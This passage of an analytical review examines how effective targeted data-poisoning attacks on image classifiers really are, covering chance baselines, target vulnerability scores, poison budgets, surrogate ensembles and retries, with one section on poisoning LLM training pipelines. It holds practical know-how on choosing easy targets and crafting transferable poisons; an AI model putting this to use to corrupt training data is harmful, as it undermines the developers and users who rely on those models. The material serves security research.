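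Let $e$ be the share of test images that a clean model gets wrong and $c$ the number of classes. If the target is a random test image and the poison class is a random choice among the $c-1$ wrong labels, the baseline is

$$b = \frac{e}{c-1}.$$

This holds even if the model's errors cluster, for example if it often misclassifies cats as dogs but never as ships, because choosing the poison class at random averages over them.

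A clean ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.04 per cent of test images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, an image has a 0.56 per cent chance of being assigned the attacker's chosen class without any poisoning. The same baseline for MobileNetV2 is 0.74 per cent. If VGG11, the third architecture, is similar, about two of the 300 from-scratch runs for each attack should have counted as successes with no poison in the data.

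Convex polytope succeeded twice and feature collision four times. Chance would produce at least four successes about one time in seven, so neither result is evidence that the attack had any effect. Bullseye Polytope's seven successes are harder to attribute to chance, but the same targets were used for all three architectures, so a single image that networks tend to misclassify could account for up to three of them. Gradient matching succeeded in 78 of 300 runs, far too many to be explained by chance.

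Rates near 1 per cent therefore can't be told apart from ordinary errors at this sample size. Distinguishing feature collision's 1.33 per cent from a baseline of about 0.65 per cent would take more than 1,000 trials, each with a network trained from scratch. A hundred trials without a success are also compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

The retry argument is weaker at the lowest success rates. If most of a 1 per cent success rate comes from the model's own mistakes, an attacker would do nearly as well by placing no poisons and waiting for the victim to retrain. The model also tends to misclassify the same difficult images each time, so waiting would rarely help an attacker whose target is an ordinary image.

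The baseline is higher in transfer learning, because a network adapted to a new task with only 2,500 images is less accurate. For the two black-box victims on CIFAR-10, it averages about 2.5 per cent, or five successes in 200 runs. Bullseye Polytope had 17 successes (8.5 per cent), which is clearly more than chance, but about two and a half points of that rate are not due to the poisons. Whether feature collision also did better than chance depends on which of the paper's two tables is right. The main text reports 7 per cent, or 14 successes, which would be very unlikely without an effect. The appendix reports 3.5 per cent, or seven successes, and chance would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time.

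A proper control requires training the same networks on clean data, counting how often each target gets the poison class, and reporting that rate next to the attack's. Xu and colleagues did part of this in one experiment, discarding the 1,135 of 9,000 pairings of target and poison class in which a clean model already gave the attacker's label. That share, about one in eight, is far above the baseline for random targets because half of their targets were images that clean models most often got wrong. Without this check, researchers who concentrate on easy targets could attribute to poisoning many mistakes that the model would have made anyway.

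This objection does not apply to high averages. A model gives each image one label, so if an experimenter tries all nine wrong labels on every CIFAR-10 target, a clean model can match the attacker's choice in at most one of the nine cases. Any average over all nine poison classes that exceeds 11.1 per cent must therefore be at least partly due to the attack.

### Why the same attack scored 26 and 79 per cent

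Gradient matching succeeded in 26 per cent of from-scratch runs on the benchmark in 2021. For Xu and colleagues' aeroplane pictures (2026), the success rate averaged 78.94 per cent over all nine poison classes. The setups differed in several ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that the numbers are arbitrary. A third measurement, by Geiping and colleagues, helps to separate the effects of those differences.

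| | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 26% | 90% | 78.94% |
| Victim's architecture | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Training | 200 epochs | 40 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Largest pixel change | 8 | 16 | not stated |
| Poisons | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Targets | 100, from all classes | 10, from all classes | 100 aeroplanes |
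| Training runs | 300 | 80 | 7,200 |

Differences in model architecture explain the first part of the gap. The 26 per cent is the average of 45 per cent against ResNet-18, 25 per cent against MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent against VGG11, and the attacker had crafted the poisons on ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues attacked only ResNet-18 and assumed the attacker knew the architecture, so the fair comparison is between 45 and 79 per cent.

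Their attacker also knew the clean training data and the training procedure, but that probably helped very little, because gradient matching needs only the images to be poisoned and one trained network. The choice of aeroplanes doesn't explain the difference either. Aeroplanes were among the harder targets in their wider experiments, so a mix of classes would probably have raised the average.

The remaining differences are the length of training and the pixel limit. When Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on the benchmark, with its limit of 8, they too got 45 per cent against ResNet-18. In their own tests they allowed changes of up to 16 and trained the victim for 40 epochs, and got 90 per cent. Either difference might explain the gap, since nobody in this comparison varied one without the other. The pixel limit is the more likely cause, because it has a large effect on the clean-label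 backdoor, which also attacks networks trained from scratch. When Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the limit from 16 to 8, that attack's success rate fell from 86 to 10 per cent.

If that is right, the two headline figures describe different attackers. One is limited to changes of up to 8 and often has to guess the architecture, while the other knows the architecture and probably has a looser limit. Which attacker is realistic depends on whether anyone inspects the images closely and whether the victim uses a standard network. A developer who downloads a popular dataset and trains a ResNet-18 on it with the usual settings is much closer to the conditions behind the 79 per cent figure.

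### When the attacker adapts

An average success rate that falls when test conditions change doesn't show that the best achievable rate is low. Most of the one-change tests changed the victim without adapting the attack. The poisons tested on unseen architectures were made for the original network, and those tested on mirrored targets were made for the unmirrored image. This is a fair test of the attacks as published, but an attacker who expected the change could have prepared for it.

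Geiping and colleagues found that attackers who prepare for data augmentation can regain most of the success it takes away. Gradient matching succeeded every time against a victim that used no augmentation. When the victim used augmentation, the rate fell to 32.5 per cent, a drop similar to those Schwarzschild and colleagues found. The rate rose to 91.25 per cent when Geiping and colleagues randomly mirrored and cropped the poisons while crafting them, so that only changes that survived mirroring and cropping remained. These averages cover ten targets each and have wide margins of error, but the recovery is too large to be noise.

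The same approach also works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, though less well. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 alone succeeded 8 per cent of the time against VGG11. Poisons crafted on six networks at once, two of each architecture in the benchmark, succeeded 35 per cent of the time against VGG11 and 41 per cent on average. The attacker didn't know which architecture the victim would use, but the six networks covered all three possibilities. An attacker facing an unusual or secret design would gain less from this approach.

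Even feature collision, the weakest attack in several of the one-change tests, can succeed more often than its averages suggest. In the black-box transfer test on CIFAR-10, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised its success rate from 7 to 69 per cent by increasing the budget from 25 poisons to 250 and crafting them on several architectures at once. The attack needed both changes, since more poisons crafted on a single network gave only 17 per cent. But the fine-tuning set had only 250 images per class, and the poisons come from a single class, so an attacker with that budget has altered every image in that class that the victim uses. The success rate was 33 per cent with 100 poisons and 19.5 per cent with 50.

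Schwarzschild and colleagues doubt that attackers can place even 25 poisoned images. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between five and 14, depending on the class. Someone who controls one website could therefore poison perhaps a tenth of one class. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, that would be 0.01 per cent of the images, far less than most experiments assume.

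The count is useful, but it applies only to an attacker with a single source. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 0.01 per cent of a large dataset would be cheap to control, and their simulated attack used a far smaller share. The low budget is a stronger objection to attacks that need hundreds of poisons in one class than to poisoning in general.

Sceptics and their critics are partly measuring different things. An average success rate over architectures and setups estimates how well an attacker would do by crafting poisons in the standard way, without studying the victim. A developer deciding how much to spend on protection has to consider an attacker who studies the likely victim first. For that attacker, the better guide is the highest success rate anyone has reached under conditions like the developer's own.

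### Poisons that never arrive or do not last

All of these experiments assume that the poisons are already in the training set, and they end when training does. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that both assumptions are unrealistic for large language models. They reviewed published attacks and found that most assume the attacker can insert or change training data.

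Their main example is Meta's Llama models. Much of the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, comes from the web. The developers then remove unsafe pages, extract the useful text, and discard low-quality documents using fixed rules and other models. The data for later stages is even harder for an attacker to reach, because people produce and check it under the developer's supervision. Companies that adapt a finished model usually use small datasets of their own, which they can inspect.

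Poisons that get through may also lose their effect later. After pretraining, a model goes through instruction tuning, where it learns to follow requests from worked examples, and then preference learning, where it learns to give answers that people rate highly. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference learning could weaken or overwrite the effect of poisons from instruction tuning, and a few good examples in the user's prompt weakened it further. An attacker who places data at one stage normally has no control over the later stages and may not know what they are.

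This means that a laboratory rate is only one factor in a longer product:

$$p_{\text{field}} = P(\text{poisons enter and survive cleaning}) \times P(\text{attack works}) \times P(\text{effect survives later training}),$$

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps went well. If an attack works 80 per cent of the time in the laboratory, but its poisons have a one in four chance of reaching the training set and the effect has an even chance of surviving, $p_{\text{field}}$ is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and He and colleagues don't estimate any of the factors. Theirs is a position paper, and it shows that attack researchers have not justified their assumptions, which is different from showing that the assumptions are false. They themselves name the pipelines that collect web pages as a weak point and call for more research on practical attacks. Filters that look for unsafe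 or badly written text might also pass a poisoned document that is harmless in tone and well written.

Similar doubts exist about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) critically examines poisoning attacks on these systems as companies run them in production. Scale is an obvious reason for caution. An attacker who controls 10 per cent of the participants may need only one corrupted device in an experiment with ten, but would need a million in a system with ten million phones.

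The argument by He and colleagues is also a bigger problem than a low success rate for the claim that attackers can succeed by retrying. Retrying can make up for bad luck, but if the developer's filter detects the attacker's kind of poison, or if preference learning always erases its effect, the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first.

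## Whether the attacker needs one particular target or can choose among many

An average success rate describes an attacker who picks a target at random, which few real attackers would do. The retailer needs a filter to block one competitor's emails, but a vandal who wants to embarrass the filter's maker may be content with any mistake. The difference between their chances of success depends on how much the success rate varies from target to target.

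Attack success varies greatly with the choice of target and poison class. In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), the first version of their 2026 paper, Xu, Lu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images, running eight trials for each pairing of target and poison class. Of the 900 pairings, 528 (58.67 per cent) succeeded in all eight trials, and 157 (17.44 per cent) succeeded in three or fewer. If every pairing had shared the average success rate of 78.94 per cent, chance would have produced about 136 perfect scores and 12 scores of three or fewer. Some pairings are therefore much easier than others, but eight successes in eight trials don't prove that an attack always works, because a pairing with a true success rate of 69 per cent would succeed in all eight about one time in 20.

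### Predicting which targets are easy

Xu and colleagues rank images by a score they call ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. They train the network $M$ times on clean data, starting from different random weights and continuing for $N$ epochs each time. After every epoch they check whether the network labels the image correctly. EPA is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\},$$

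where $f_{m,n}$ is the network in run $m$ after epoch $n$, $y_t$ is the correct label, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a network is trained in three runs of four epochs and checked after each epoch, for a total of 12 checks. It mislabels a picture of a bird after the first epoch of one run and after the first two epochs of another, but labels it correctly at the other nine checks. The bird's EPA is 9/12, or 0.75. A second bird that the network labels correctly at all 12 checks has an EPA of 1. The network labels both birds correctly at the end of every run, so their final accuracy is the same, but the first bird's lower EPA predicts that it is easier to poison. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, or 4,000 checks per image.

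Xu and colleagues hypothesize that images that are hard to classify are easy to poison. The idea comes from linear classifiers, where a small shift of the boundary between two classes is enough to change the label of an image close to it. Distance from the boundary is a poor guide to how easily an image can be poisoned in neural networks, so they look at how readily the network learns the image instead.

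To test it, they took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes, tried every wrong label, and trained eight victims per pairing, for a total of 72,000 runs. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the hard targets and 93.83 per cent on the easy ones. Each group of 50 is a twentieth of its class, so these rates compare only the extremes.

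Images in the middle of the EPA range seem closer in vulnerability to those at the low end than to those at the high end. Xu and colleagues use three cars as illustrations. Attacks succeeded 22 per cent of the time against the car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90 per cent against the one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99 per cent against the one with an EPA of 0.0275. The images that resist attack seem mostly to be those that the network classifies correctly almost from the first epoch in every run.

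This may be why EPA predicts so little for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so a linear relationship would explain about 2 per cent of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, or about 26 per cent of the variation. A correlation can understate a relationship that is flat over most of its range, but EPA is still a poor guide to whether gradient matching would work on a typical aeroplane image.

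The network's final confidence in the correct label takes less computation to obtain than EPA, but it predicted attack success less well. In a test on aeroplanes with "bird" as the poison class, Xu and colleagues compared images with very high EPA (0.9955 on average) and somewhat lower EPA (0.9249). The clean network's average confidence in the correct label was above 99 per cent for both groups, but the attack succeeded 46.8 per cent of the time on the first group and 90.5 per cent on the second.

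### The choice of wrong label

The success rate also depends on which label the attacker wants the image to get, which doesn't affect the image's EPA. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67 per cent with the least favourable poison class to 93 per cent with the most favourable. For cats, the range was only 92 to 99 per cent. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two further measures that take the poison class into account.

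The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the smallest single change to a clean network's weights that gives the target the wrong label, where the change has to follow the gradient $g$ that pushes the network towards that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

Here $w_c$ stands for the clean weights. A small $\delta$ suggests an easy target. Computing $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels requires no training and takes about 1.3 seconds.

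The budget lower bound $\tau$ is calculated for the weights that this step produces. At those weights, the clean data pull the network back towards the correct label, and training can settle there only if there are enough poisons to cancel the pull. An earlier theorem gives $\tau$, the smallest share of poisoned data that could do so. Xu and colleagues report the average $\tau$ for the easiest and the hardest poison class of each type of target, and these averages range from 0.04 to 0.34 per cent of the training set, or roughly 20 to 170 images. An attack might need fewer poisons than this, because other weights may also mislabel the target and may be easier to reach.

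Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest poison class for each of the ten types of target. $\delta$ ranked the two classes in the wrong order when the target was a cat or a horse, and $\tau$ did so when it was a dog or a horse. Both measures were more useful for telling apart images with similar EPA.

### How far the pattern holds

Xu and colleagues found a gap between hard and easy targets in most of their tests, but it reversed in some. Where a cell below has two figures, each is for a different poison class.

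| Test | Success on high-EPA targets | Success on low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18, aeroplanes | 47% | 94% |
| Feature collision, transfer learning | 1% | 28% |
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | 50% | 95% |
| Gradient matching, VGG-13 | 9%, 22% | 100%, 100% |
| Bullseye Polytope, VGG-13 | 0%, 0% | 69%, 66% |
| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet | 66%, 78% | 25%, 53% |
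| Bullseye Polytope, TinyImageNet | 72%, 59% | 34%, 75% |

On VGG-13, Bullseye Polytope succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the easy targets, hardly ever on those in the middle (3 per cent for one poison class and 0 for the other), and never on the hard ones. If an attack succeeded two-thirds of the time on one target in 20 and never on the rest, an experimenter who drew targets at random would report a success rate of about 3 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 2.33 per cent for Bullseye Polytope against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their networks and settings were different, so their few successes may not have followed this pattern, but a rate that low doesn't rule out an attack that works well on a small number of targets.

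However, the VGG-13 test was small. The averages and spreads that Xu and colleagues report are consistent with groups of only four targets with eight runs each, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

EPA failed on TinyImageNet. With gradient matching, the targets predicted to be easiest were harder to poison than those predicted to be hard, and those in the middle were the easiest of all, with success rates of 84 and 94 per cent. Xu and colleagues blame underfitting. Each class has only 500 training images, so the network never learns the classes well and its predictions during training are erratic. Another possible reason is that the dataset has 200 classes. A network that is unsure about an image may favour any of the other 199, which doesn't make it easier to push towards the one the attacker wants. The groups seem to have been tiny here as well, so chance may also have contributed.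 Whatever the cause, we can't assume that EPA works on large datasets with many classes, which most real image classifiers train on.

### What a bigger budget buys

A larger poisoning budget only partly makes up for a hard target. Xu and colleagues varied the budget for the ten hardest and ten easiest CIFAR-10 targets, as ranked by EPA. On the hard targets, the success rate was 64 per cent with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, peaked at 78 per cent with 2 per cent poisoned, and was 73 per cent with 5 per cent poisoned. On the easy targets, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training set was enough for a 70 per cent success rate.

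Fifty poisons aimed at an easy target did about as well as 2,500 aimed at a hard one, so being free to choose the target helped about as much as having fifty times as many poisons. Most attackers could not place anywhere near 2,500 altered images.

The choice of target matters most when the poisoning budget is small. In a separate test on pictures of dogs, which are easy to poison as a class, a budget of 1 per cent gave at least 96 per cent success on both hard and easy targets. At 0.1 per cent, success was 26 per cent on hard targets and 66 per cent on easy ones. Experiments with large budgets therefore tend to understate how much a real attacker gains by choosing an easy target.

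### Earlier evidence

Xu and colleagues were not the first to notice that targets differ. Huang and colleagues used poisoned frogs to attack the first 20 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and found success "highly variable" from one aeroplane to the next. They concluded that the particular image mattered more than the pair of classes. (The text of their appendix gives 20 training runs per image, and the caption of the graph gives 12.)

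They also tried every combination of poison class and target class, with ten training runs for each. Every combination could work, with trucks the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. In the later data from Xu and colleagues, trucks were easier targets than aeroplanes, and cats and dogs were among the easiest. A ranking of classes from one attack may not hold for another.

The most detailed explanation of why some targets are easier to attack comes from a much simpler kind of model. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied attacks on groups of similar inputs to a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary. They trained the model on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and attacked 4,338 groups of low earners, each defined by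 up to three characteristics, such as occupation and sex. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified at least half of the group. They measured an attack's difficulty as the number of poisoned examples it needed, divided by the number of clean training examples.

Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size and differed only in relationship status, "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. The clean model classified both perfectly, but the first had a difficulty of 0.07 (roughly 1,100 poisons) and the second 0.02 (roughly 310). *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an earlier interactive article on the same experiments, reports a wider gap, with 1,490 poisons for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, but the never-married group is presumably much larger.

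The difficulty of attacking a group was predicted by how much damage a successful attack would do elsewhere, not by the group's size or the clean model's accuracy on it. To measure this damage, Rose and colleagues looked for the model that misclassified the group while fitting the rest of the clean data as well as possible, and compared its loss on the clean data with that of the clean model. If the difference is small, the decision boundary can move past the group with little effect on other examples, which makes the attack easier. If it is large, the attacker needs enough poisons to outweigh all the other examples that the move would misclassify. In their two-dimensional test data, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack, while one in the middle of a cluster needed more than 800 poisons because moving the boundary past it would also misclassify its neighbours.

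Shafahi and colleagues had given a similar reason for picking outliers as targets: the boundary near an isolated image can move without much effect on accuracy. This also helps explain why a network's confidence is a poor guide to how easy an image is to attack, because an image can be far from the boundary and still have few neighbours to hold the boundary in place.

Rose and colleagues also found that nearly every group was easy to attack when the clean model was inaccurate. When it was accurate, attacks were harder on average, but the difficulty varied far more between groups. In one well-separated dataset, the amount of poison needed ranged from just over 5 per cent of the training set to just under 36 per cent. A more accurate model may therefore still have a few groups that are easy to attack, which a low average success rate would hide. It is uncertain whether this holds for deep networks,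 because the study tested only linear models on simple data and let the attacker choose the labels of the poisons.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

Let $s(x, y)$ be an attack's success rate on target $x$ with poison class $y$. An experimenter who draws targets and labels at random estimates the average of $s$. Xu and colleagues want evaluators to report success on the targets with the highest EPA, which is close to the minimum of $s$. The minimum is the attacker's worst case, but when the attacker can choose freely, the defender's worst case is the maximum of $s$.

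Each figure tests a different claim. The claim that an attack can change the label of any image should be tested on the hardest images, because an average that includes many easy targets makes it look better supported than it is. But a model is safe only if even its easiest targets resist attack. On VGG-13, Bullseye Polytope would look harmless by the first standard, since it had no successes on the hardest targets. The model would still fail the second standard, because the attack succeeded on some of the easiest ones.

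Xu and colleagues added the argument about the worst case later. In 2025, they described targeted poisoning as an increasingly serious threat with high success rates, and set out to learn which images were most exposed to it. In the 2026 revision, they ask whether the attacks are as effective as people think. Their main finding, that some targets are much easier to attack than others, is relevant to both questions.

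Even an attacker who needs one of the hardest twentieth of aeroplane targets would succeed, on average, in 47.28 per cent of attempts. This assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and controls 1 per cent of the data, which is generous to the attacker. Under those assumptions, the figure supports the view that the threat is real far more than it supports the sceptics' view.

### One email, one face or any error

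The retailer needs the filter to mark emails written by its competitor as spam, so it can't choose the target or the label. The same is true of an attacker who wants a face recognition system at a staffed entrance to mistake one particular person for another. For these attackers, the only success rate that matters is $s(x, y)$ for the specific target and label they need.

The retailer's chance of success could lie anywhere between the rates for the easiest and hardest targets, but there is some reason to expect it to be low. A plain business email that any filter trained on clean data learns to pass early in training is the textual equivalent of a high-EPA image. If so, the hardest-target figures that Xu and colleagues recommend are the right ones for judging this attack, and a defender who looked only at the easiest targets would overestimate the risk. A person with an unusual face, or few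 similar faces in the training data, might be an easier target.

Attackers who produce the input themselves have more freedom to choose a target. A spammer who wants one offer to get through can write 100 versions of it and poison the filter to accept whichever looks easiest, although the versions would be similar and might all be hard to get through. A gang that needs any one of its members to get past the camera has a similar choice, limited by the size of the gang. For both, the average success rate across targets understates the threat, and the success rate on the hardest target understates it even more.

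An attacker who can choose among targets has to know which ones are easy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help with this, but argue that the added risk is small because attackers could always find easy targets by trying many attacks. Their experiment suggests that the measures would save considerable computation. They needed 72,000 attack runs to measure success on 1,000 images, whereas 100 clean training runs are enough to compute the EPA of all 10,000 test images. The attacker would still need data and a network similar to the victim's.

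Defenders can use the same ranking to decide which inputs a person should review. Unlike the attacker, they may be dealing with a target that nobody has written yet, such as a future email, and whose correct label is unknown. For this situation, Xu and colleagues offer a variant of EPA that measures the share of checks on which the network gives its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right. The variant tracks EPA closely for images with high scores, but its correlation with the success of gradient matching was even weaker, at −0.095.

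### Targets that the model already gets wrong

An attacker who is content with any error has the widest choice of targets and so has little need to poison anything, because every classifier makes mistakes and anyone who can query it can look for them. In the census experiments, the clean model already misclassified at least half of the people in 1,602 of the 4,338 groups. Rose and colleagues left these groups out of their analysis because an attack with no poisons would have counted as a success.

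Many of the easy targets in the 72,000-run experiment must be images that the clean network already misclassified. That network labelled 82.66 per cent of cats correctly. Each class has 1,000 test images, so about 173 cats were misclassified before any poisoning, and the 50 cats with the lowest EPA presumably came almost entirely from among them. High success on such images shows that the attacker can replace one wrong label with another. This is almost useless to the vandal, but useful to someone who needs a specific mistake, such as a weapon that the system labels as safe.

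Attackers gain most from choosing their target when they want an error on an input that the clean model would have got right, and several results show that they gain substantially. In the transfer learning tests, Xu and colleagues used only images that the clean network labelled correctly at the end of every run. Attacks still succeeded far more often on the easy images than on the hard ones, at 28 per cent against 1 per cent with feature collision and 95 per cent against 50 per cent with Bullseye Polytope. Gradient matching caused aeroplanes to be misclassified as birds 90.5 per cent of the time, although the clean network had labelled those aeroplanes correctly with near-total confidence.

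The outliers that Shafahi and colleagues attacked in 2018 also met this condition, since they were the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence. The success rate rose from 53 to 70 per cent, the smallest gain of these, but the 53 per cent was an average that already included some easy targets. The gain may also have been small because they chose targets by final confidence, which Xu and colleagues found to be of little use.

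## Which random seeds the attacker controls and whether repeated attempts are independent

When an attacker tries again with the same target and label, the chance of a better result depends on what differs between the attempts. A program derives its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so it makes the same choices each time it runs with the same seed. Papers on poisoning use "seed" for several things, and the attacker normally controls only one of them.

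| Seed | What it sets | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting seed | The starting point of the poisons and the surrogates' initial weights | The attacker |
| Training seed | The victim's initial weights, the order of the data, and any random cropping or mirroring | The victim |
| Benchmark seed | The target, the poison class and the images to poison in an experiment | The researcher |

The attacker can change the crafting seed freely, and each new value may give a different set of poisons. The victim controls the training seed, so the attacker can't choose a run in which the attack succeeds and can only wait for the victim to train again.

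The seed that picks a benchmark's target has no counterpart in a real attack, because the attacker already knows which image they want misclassified. Geiping and colleagues used ten such seeds for their CIFAR-10 results. One selects an image of a dog to be misclassified as a frog, and another selects a frog to be misclassified as a truck. They tuned their method on a separate group of seeds so that the tuning could not favour the targets in their results, and they encourage other researchers to draw new seeds.

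Changing the benchmark seed replaces the target, the label and the poisons together, so results across seeds can't show whether a second attempt on a failed case would work.

A training seed can also be predictable. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, fine-tuned language models on poisoned data to test a detection method. They set no seed for 18 of the models, so the software used its default. An attacker could look up such a default, but would also need to know the victim's code and the whole training set to benefit from it, because any other difference changes the course of training.

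A fixed seed matters more to the argument that retries make up for a low success rate. A victim who retrains on the same data with the same seed and settings gets nearly the same model, so an attack that failed the first time will probably fail again. If the poisons stay in the dataset, retraining counts as a new attempt only if the victim changes the seed, the settings or the rest of the data.

### When the attacker trains the model

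An attacker who trains a model and publishes it controls both the crafting seed and the training seed. This attacker can train 59 models with different seeds, test each on the target, and publish only one that makes the desired mistake, so nobody else sees the failures. If each run has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent.

But such an attacker hardly needs clean-label poisons, because it is much easier to add the target to the training set with the wrong label or to alter the finished model directly. Subtle poisons are useful to a publisher mainly if other people will inspect the training data or repeat the training. The publisher also loses some control if users fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning uses its own seed.

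Most research doesn't consider this attacker. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker can add training examples but can't change the training algorithm or control the order of the data.

### Crafting again and keeping the best set

In gradient matching, the crafting seed sets the small random change that each poison starts with. Geiping and colleagues then adjust this change over 250 steps. They run eight restarts from different starting points and keep the best result. They found extra restarts useful when they also added surrogate models.

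Choosing the best poison set helps only if its score on the surrogates predicts how well it will work on the victim. In one test of MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues found that the score stopped improving after about 25 crafting steps, while success against newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200 steps. They conclude that the crafting score alone isn't enough to judge how well the poisons will work.

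The attacker could instead train complete networks on each set of poisons and count the successes, but small counts are misleading. Suppose 20 sets each have a true success rate of 5 per cent, and the attacker tests each set on ten networks. There is an 83 per cent chance that at least one set will succeed on two or more networks. The attacker would then release a set with a measured success rate of at least 20 per cent but a true rate of 5 per cent.

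Huang and colleagues also tested how much the crafting seed matters. They crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images aimed at the same picture of a bird, changing only the seed, and trained 300 victim models on each set. The results were almost identical across the six sets, with about half of the victims in each labelling the bird a dog.

In this case an attacker who crafted six sets and picked the best would have gained nothing. The poisons, the target and the victim's settings were the same across the 300 runs, so only the training seed can explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. The simple retry formula works as written here. If the victim retrained five times with new seeds, the chance of at least one success would be about 97 per cent.

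The experiment covers only one bird and one attack. MetaPoison averages over many surrogates, which may even out differences between crafting seeds. Gradient matching usually relies on a single surrogate, so its results may depend more on the starting point, which could be why restarts help.

### Fitting the poisons to many possible victims

An attacker who can't choose the training seed needs poisons that work for as many seeds as possible. MetaPoison tries to do this with 24 surrogate models. After each adjustment of the poisons, Huang and colleagues train every surrogate a little further on clean data. When a surrogate reaches the end of its training, they restart it from new random weights.

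The success rate rose with the number of surrogates until there were about 24, then levelled off. Restarting the surrogates from new weights seems to have mattered less. The average success rate was 60 per cent with restarts and 51 per cent without, which Huang and colleagues call a modest but significant improvement. They mention 100 victim runs, and if each average comes from 100 runs, the gap could well be due to chance.

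Gradient matching, unlike MetaPoison, already works with one surrogate, so it gains less from additional ones. Geiping and colleagues compared one and four ResNet-18 surrogates on the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Using four raised the success rate against ResNet-18 from 45 to 55 per cent but hardly changed it against MobileNetV2 (36 to 37 per cent) or VGG11 (8 to 7 per cent). Additional surrogates of the same architecture may help when the training seed is unknown, but they don't help when the victim's architecture is. Only a mixture of architectures raised the rate against VGG11 substantially.

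A cheaper way to prepare for an unknown victim comes from He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*. They name uncertainty about the victim's training as a major obstacle to poisoning, including its initial weights, its training algorithm and its architecture. Their method, SAPA, looks for the small change to a surrogate's weights that would harm the attack most, and crafts poisons that should work even after that change. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

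$$\min_{D_p}\ \max_{\|v\| \le \rho}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p);\, w^* + v\big),$$

where $w^*$ are the weights after training on the poisoned data, $v$ is the change to them and $\rho$ limits its size. The idea is that a victim with a different seed will end up with somewhat different weights, so the poisons shouldn't depend on the exact weights of one surrogate. The method doesn't need a large collection of surrogates, because it estimates the worst nearby weights from a gradient. For targeted attacks, He and colleagues add this step to gradient matching.

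In the CIFAR-10 test, the poisons were crafted on ResNet-18 and the victim was then varied. The poison budget was 1 per cent and the pixel limit was 16.

| Victim | Gradient matching | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 36.2% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained with Adam | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-18, trained with mix-up | 58.4% | 65.5% |

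A vision transformer is an image model with quite a different design from the other three, and mix-up training blends pairs of images and their labels. SAPA added about five to seven percentage points in every row, so its advantage carried over to models and training methods that the attacker hadn't used. The standard errors in the main experiments are around three points, so a gain of this size in one row could be chance. But He and colleagues also found a gain in all 12 combinations of dataset, pixel limit and budget they report for ResNet-18 victims.

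The gain was often larger where the attack was weak without SAPA. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, SAPA raised the success rate from 11.3 to 31.6 per cent at a pixel limit of 4 and a budget of 1 per cent. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need eight attempts instead of 25 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

He et al. also compared SAPA with larger ensembles and more restarts. SAPA did better than small ensembles and about as well as large ones, which took far longer to run. But SAPA's improvement in success rate was much smaller than the drop when the victim used a different kind of model. Against the vision transformer, SAPA succeeded less often than ordinary gradient matching did against ResNet-18.

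### Why failures on one target tend to go together

Better crafting raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, but repeated attempts on one target may still add little. As before, $P$ is the success rate of a randomly drawn target. Suppose attempts are independent given the target. If the target's success rate is $s$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-s)^k$. An attacker who draws one target and stays with it therefore fails every time with probability $\mathbb{E}[(1-P)^k]$, the average of $(1-s)^k$ over all targets.

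The curve $(1-s)^k$ bends upwards as $s$ varies between 0 and 1. For any such curve, the average of its values is at least its value at the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-P)^k\big] \ge (1-p)^k.$$

With two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of the success rate between targets:

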